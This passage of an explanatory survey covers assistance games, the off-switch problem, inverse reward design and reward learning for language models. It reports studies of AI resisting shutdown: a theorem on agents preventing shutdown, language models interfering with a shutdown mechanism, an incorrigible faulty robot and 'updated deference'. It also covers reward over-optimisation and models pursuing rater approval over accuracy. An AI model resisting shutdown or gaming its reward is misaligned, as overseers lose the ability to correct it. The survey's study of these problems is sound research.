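| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 7.90 | 4.89 |

Deferring to a perfect judge is best in every row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse on average by deferring to such a judge, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot useful information, and a rational decision-maker can't be worse off on average for having more information if getting it has no downside. When the human can make mistakes, a robot with 50 per cent confidence should still defer as long as the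 human errs less than 45 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent confidence that limit falls to about 1.2 per cent.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's value. P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If lightning hit the switch at random, the slope would be zero and only the loss would remain.

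A robot should not always defer to people. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The paper also shows that designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

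According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and colleagues found a similar trade-off between obedience and usefulness. When people make mistakes, a robot can serve them better by sometimes disobeying, but only if it has a good model of their preferences.

An agent with settled preferences has no such reason to wait. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley showing that, under six assumptions, an agent will prevent its shutdown if it prefers what happens when nobody presses its shutdown button, and will cause its shutdown if it prefers what happens when somebody does. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave leading language models an unfinished task and an explicit shutdown mechanism, and that some of the models interfered with the mechanism, though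 this doesn't show that they were trying to preserve themselves.

### A wrong starting point

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the possibilities that matter. If the robot had ruled out −12 in advance, it would treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming error could make a robot ignore instructions. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it chooses the risky action whatever it is told about θ.

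The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, or 2.5 on average. This outweighs any gain to the human in the other cases, where the robot can earn at most 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. Whatever the faulty robot infers about θ from the human's order, it still calculates that carrying on is better.

Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the robot does something else, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to avoid them, but then robots that work properly also shut down and achieve nothing. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button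 leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off.

One remedy, which Carey attributes to Milli and colleagues, is for the robot to obey for a fixed number of steps while checking how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that a system that guards against some errors still cannot be corrected when it has others. He recommends shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on an entire prior being right. *Human Control* (2023) later made the required assumptions more explicit. It proves that a robot playing an assistance game will respect shutdown under four conditions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything the human has observed.

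### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Even a robot with a suitable prior may stop deferring. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. Suppose it could also disable the switch, study people for a while and work out with 95 per cent accuracy whether the action is good. This would be worth 5 − 11 × 0.05 = 4.45 on average, more than the 2.8 from deferring to a human who errs a fifth of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as an important limitation.

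The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, developed a general objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty about what people want in an article called *updated deference*. Once a machine has learned everything it can about people's wishes, it has no further reason to defer and will act on its conclusions. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine that has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so once it has asked about that, it has no further reason to defer to its makers.

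Making the machine believe that it can't learn people's wishes by watching them is an obvious fix, but it would also leave the machine with no reason to think that people will do better once they have switched it off. Even if people do things that are good under every remaining hypothesis about what they want, the machine can probably find something better under all of them.

In the exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell maintained that the machine would let itself be switched off, and stressed that it starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. He also rejected the complaint that learning people's wishes only replaces one thing programmers must get right with another. He argued that although nobody can write down the square root of a trillion-digit number from memory, people can write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky agreed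 that this is progress, but replied that if the rule for learning is wrong, the machine will pursue the wrong result and still won't accept a shutdown.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". A machine that stops deferring does little harm if it has converged to the right purpose, but if it has converged to a wrong one, people lose the off switch when they most need it. The objection is therefore serious unless someone can show that a prior leads to the right reward, which nobody can do with human behaviour as the only evidence.

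### A written reward as evidence

A machine can also learn from the reward that its designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer intended, and interpret it in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in those situations:

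P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In the paper's main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training maps contain none. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should conclude that it cannot learn anything about lava from Alice's reward.

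The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty in mind. Suppose a route across one square of lava takes 4 steps, a detour takes 8, and each step costs 1. The robot thinks that the lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10:

| Route | Average value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average of the plausible rewards crosses the lava, just as it would if it had no uncertainty. The researchers' robot plans for the worst plausible reward, so it goes around the lava.

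They tested this on maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. When the robot could identify each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square, none of which directly identified lava. It still avoided the lava when the written reward was based directly on the measurements. When the reward depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

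Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good surprises. It would walk around the unfamiliar square even if the square held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features, and they did not test any rewards written by real people.

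### Solving larger games

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might believe about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state. Solving one is much easier than solving a general game between two players with private information, but still impractical for most realistic tasks. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work only covered problems with fewer than 20 possible goals.

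Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that hasn't seen the plan tries to help. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own changes helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building.

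Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

The assistant also needs a model of the human to train with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with real players. After three minutes, the players had finished 25 per cent of a house. A model trained to maximise reward had finished 79 per cent, one that only imitated people 9 per cent, and one that combined imitation with planning 26 per cent. Training with models of this last kind produced the best assistants.

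With that model in the human's place, the researchers compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the first stages of training a chatbot:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the human model placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the builder will do | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

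Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an experienced human player. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from corrections in a complicated task. But the players followed a fixed plan that they could see on the screen, and the study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

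Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar way, as an alternative to reward models based on people's ratings. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Two papers from 2026 move in this direction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* recasts the assistance game as a conversation in which the assistant can ask questions before it acts. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trains an assistant on requests with details removed, using a simulated user who may run out of patience.

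### Wishes that change or conflict

The original assistance game has one human, whose θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let θ change from one round to the next. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant responds, and both find out what reward they earned. The human and the assistant have to work out over time what the human's actions should mean.

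With ten possible wishes and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The researchers still found efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would earn. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The guarantee holds only if both players follow the algorithms, which real people wouldn't do, and if the sequence of wishes doesn't depend on what happens in the game. The researchers proved that learning faces fundamental limits without the second condition. An assistant's actions often change what people want next; for example, a person who has just had a coffee may not want another.

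Astral Codex Ten points out that people also want things without wanting their consequences, and want different things on good and bad days. An assistance game therefore needs normative assumptions, just as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.

When a robot serves several people, learning more about what they want may not help it decide what to do. Suppose an action is worth +10 to one member of a household and −12 to another. The numbers are the same as in the off-switch example, but here the robot can know both people's wishes perfectly and still not know whether to act. If it asks, the answer will depend on whom it asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives as a possible extension of their game, but somebody would first have to decide how much each person's wishes count.

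## Inferring rewards in language models

Developers usually train chat assistants using example answers, people's comparisons of answers and automatic checks, rather than by solving an assistance game. These methods are closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which is easiest to see if we treat writing as a series of actions.

### Writing as a Markov decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, including the user's request, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are certain, because adding "blue" to "The sky is" always gives "The sky is blue". (They become uncertain again when a user replies or the model uses a tool.)

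The model's policy gives the probability of each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. Fine-tuning on example answers minimises

−Σ log π(next token | text so far)

over the tokens that the experts wrote. This is behavioural cloning, so errors can compound over a long answer as they do over a robot's movements.

Cloning produces no reward, so a developer who wants the model to improve on the examples has to get one elsewhere. The examples don't determine a unique reward, even when the dynamics are known exactly. Fu, Luo and Levine's proof that a learner can recover a reward requires links between states that are missing here, because each text can be reached in only one way. Without discounting, we could add 10 to the reward for "The sky" and subtract 10 from the reward for every text that continues it by one token. The two changes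 would cancel in every finished text that starts with "The sky", so the total reward and the writer's behaviour would stay the same.

### A reward from example texts

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted a method called inverse soft Q-learning, which adds one term to the cloning loss. For each token a that the expert adds to a text s, giving the text s′, the model minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ[log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²

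The function v estimates the value of a text. Apart from a scale factor, the expression in square brackets is Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula for the rewards that fit a softmax expert. The extra term therefore favours small rewards, as Ng and Russell's penalty did. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary cloning.

On language models with up to 3 billion parameters, the method gave small improvements in summarising, translation and school mathematics, and the models' answers were more varied. The researchers then checked whether the inferred reward was higher for better answers. This table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

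| Task and measure of quality | Inferred reward | Reward from cloning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, words shared with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, similarity to a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics, correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

These correlations come from a version that also trained on some of the model's own answers. The reward was least informative in mathematics, where a solution can look like an expert's and still end in the wrong number. The other two measures score similarity to a reference text, which is also the goal of imitation.

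### Rewards from human comparisons

The more common source of a reward is a reward model trained on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt x and picks the better one, y₁ or y₂. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

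This is the softmax rule for two options. Training adjusts a neural network r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The method assumes that people follow a single reward and make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward between two answers is large. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer short answers and 40 per cent always prefer long ones. The formula gives short answers an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same as if every rater chose them 60 per cent of the time. A bias shared by all the raters, such as being impressed by confident writing, becomes part of the reward.

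Reward models also reflect values that come from the language models they are built on rather than from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama models and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of comparison data from the same source.

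### Reading a reward off the policy

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning trains the language model to score highly without moving too far from its starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the original model and KL measures how far the new one has moved from it. The number β is now the weight of a penalty, so a smaller β allows larger changes. The best policy is

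π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, which makes A worth 1 more, and the original model is equally likely to write either. With β = 1, the best policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times as often. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into near certainty.

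Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. This makes it possible to train the language model on the comparisons directly, by minimising

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

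where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This method, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it worked at least as well as the longer procedure.

We can now calculate a reward from how training changed the model's probabilities. If training doubles the probability of one answer and leaves another's unchanged, the first answer's reward is 0.69β higher. But comparing answers to the same prompt can't determine the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, so we can't use the reward to decide whether a good answer to one question matters more than a good answer to another. The formula also gives a reward for any two models that can write the same texts, even if neither was trained on a reward. Like the log-policy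 reward for a softmax expert, this reward may only restate how the model behaves.

### How accurate reward models are

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. This table compares the best reward model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked to judge the answers:

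| Part of the test | Best reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Questions with several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Both did worst on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short computer program can check perfectly. More recently, *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 per cent of the time, just short of the roughly 90 per cent that developers commonly want before using a judge for training.

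A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Malik and colleagues found that results can be much worse when the two models come from different model families. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that the spread of the scores also matters. A reward model that gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 always ranks them correctly, but the language model learns very slowly from such a small difference. A less accurate reward model with widely spaced scores can improve the language model more in the same training time.

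### When the score rises and quality falls

As with the judges of robots, training changes the answers that the reward model has to score. Suppose an answer of n hundred words is worth 4n − n²/2 to readers, so that the best length is 400 words. Raters compare answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model fits a straight line to their choices:

| Length in words | Value to readers | Reward model's score |
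|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 600 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 800 | 0 | 17.5 |

This reward model ranks every pair of answers in the original data correctly. Training a language model to raise its score improves the answers until they reach 400 words. Beyond that length, the score keeps rising but the answers get worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher score means a lower true reward. It describes a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a fixed reward model so that they could measure the true reward throughout training. The true reward rose at first and then fell. The rise was proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, so quadrupling the divergence doubled the gain.

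Collecting more comparisons of the original model's answers may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model learns from answers unlike the ones it later scores. The paper proposes repeatedly correcting the reward model to fit the language model's current answers, which requires no new comparisons. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

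### Learning to reason from expert solutions

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer and supply the reward. Essays and poems have no such checker, but there are many good examples of them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses such examples in a contest similar to generative adversarial imitation learning.

One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic is given this answer alongside an expert's and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward for labeling correctly, and the policy receives one when the critic chooses its answer instead of the expert's. If the critic declares a tie, both receive part of the reward, which keeps training stable when the two answers are equally good.

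Cai and colleagues tested the method on a number puzzle, a set of harder mathematics problems and poetry. In the puzzle, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24:

| Training | Number puzzle, correct | Harder mathematics, correct | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Cloning expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Contest with the critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
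| Program that checks answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The puzzle results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other results from one with 7 billion. On the puzzle, the model learned to try another combination when the first gave too high a result. It can't delete a token, but it can correct a mistake in the text that follows. A language model, GPT-5, compared the poems, so the last column doesn't measure human readers' preferences.

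A critic can also learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this by changing the labels. The model's own solutions count as positive examples if they reach the expert's final answer, which also avoids AGILE's problem of labelling successes as failures. The negative examples include expert solutions with errors added, so the critic can't separate the two groups by style alone.

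Their method beat cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. In the most successful case, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 70.1 to 85.8 per cent. There the researchers scored each solution only at its last token. When they scored every token, accuracy fell to 38.4 per cent. They can also use the learned reward to choose the best of several solutions and to help find the step where a solution goes wrong.

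Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external checker, but it compares a solution's final answer with the expert's, which is very close to what a checker does in school mathematics. Part of the gain probably comes from that comparison, which would be harder to make for an essay because an essay has no final answer.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to treat a trained language model as the expert and infer what reward would explain its behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) trained two small models to write less toxic text, then inferred a reward by comparing the models' output with text from before that training. They used a margin method similar to Abbeel and Ng's.

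Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead, using the Bradley–Terry formula and five rounds of data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contained four answers by the original model. In each case, the researchers had trained the model themselves and knew its reward. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each of these tests:

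| Study | What the model was trained for | What the recovered reward had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Less toxic text | Tell toxic from non-toxic sentences | 84.2% and 88.5% |
| Bou and colleagues | Helpfulness | Put the trained model's answer above the original's | 72.5% and 72.9% |
| Beigi and colleagues | High scores from one of five reward models | Rank pairs as that reward model did | 83.8% to 87.8% |

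The first test measures recovery only indirectly. An exact copy of the original reward would have made the same mistakes, but both rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered classified sentences slightly better than the original did. Beigi and colleagues used a more direct test. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards, and GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to those of the originally trained models 46 to 49 per cent of the time, close to an even split.

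Ambiguity remained even in these small experiments. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training and found eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it also means they couldn't tell from the model's behaviour which one it had been trained on.

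Using a poorly determined reward can be harmful. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward from their first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, changing the subject or stopping abruptly. Rewards from later rounds, which were less uncertain, didn't cause this. The uncertainty estimates also rose for text unlike the training data, so a developer can use them to tell where not to trust the reward.

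A recovered reward can help correct a model's behaviour. Beigi and colleagues split the reward they recovered into features and looked for ones that were unusually high in examples of bad behaviour. In a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. In a model that was too cautious, penalising the features they found cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful for problems nobody has noticed yet.

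It is harder to find out what a model would do in situations the data don't cover. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests using the whole set of rewards compatible with a model's outputs to put bounds on the estimated probability of harm under new conditions. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 50,000 prompts has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one of them. If the sample includes none, a reward that explains every answer in it will reveal nothing about the misbehaviour.

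### Written rules, graders and examples

Developers can also state directly what they want. They can give a written rule, such as "refuse requests for help with a crime", to a language model that grades answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which such a model uses a written rubric to supply the comparisons. Cai and colleagues describe training with automatic checkers as the standard way to teach reasoning, and note that other researchers use a language model with a detailed rubric where no checker exists.

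*RewardBench 2* itself combines several of these. To label its answers, Malik and colleagues used programs for precise instructions, two language models that had to agree for factual accuracy, and written rubrics with human checks for safety. Each method leaves something different to infer:

| What people supply | What the training still has to infer |
|---|---|
| Example answers | Which features of the examples matter |
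| Comparisons | Why people preferred one answer, and how far that applies to new answers |
| Written rules or rubrics | What the words mean in a particular case, and which rule matters more |
| A program that checks answers | Anything the program doesn't check |

Examples are most useful for conveying qualities that people can recognise but not describe, such as what makes a poem good. They can also show how a general rule applies. A rule against giving dangerous advice doesn't specify how much a model may tell a doctor about overdoses, but a few example answers can help show the limit.

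### Understanding intentions and pursuing them

One view is that inferring intentions matters less now because language models have already learned about them from human text. A robot trained on photographs of cups on tables can't infer that it should avoid breaking a vase, but a short instruction may be enough for a language model trained on many descriptions of people upset about broken things. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on *RewardBench 2* support this view. Its average score was within five points of the best reward model's, and it did better in mathematics.

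The opposing view is that knowing what people want doesn't make a model act on it. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. A programming assistant also has to understand common mistakes in order to correct them, but it should write code like the best programmers in its training data. The model learns both good and bad behaviour from the text, so something else has to select between them.

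In the formula for the best policy, reversing the sign of the reward r makes training favour the answers that people like least, even though the original model and its knowledge are the same. Joselowitz and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their smaller model. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 12.4 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 6.2 per cent after training on a well-recovered reward and 16.5 per cent after training on a poor one.

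The two views are compatible. What a model has already learned can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs, because they only have to pick out an idea such as "helpful", not teach it from scratch. This resembles Armstrong's optimistic outcome for learning from a few labelled examples. But the developer still has to make sure training picks out the right idea, and a model that has learned a lot about people has more ideas that training could pick out.

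Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, preferring the more accurate answer in 950 and a wrong but persuasive one in the other 50. The aim "be accurate" explains 950 of the choices, while "write what raters will approve of" explains all 1,000. A model that can predict the raters' mistakes will score higher by pursuing the second aim, so a better understanding of raters could make this problem worse. More comparisons by the same raters would only strengthen the evidence for the second aim. To favour accuracy, developers need to find some cases where the raters were wrong and reward the accurate answer in them.
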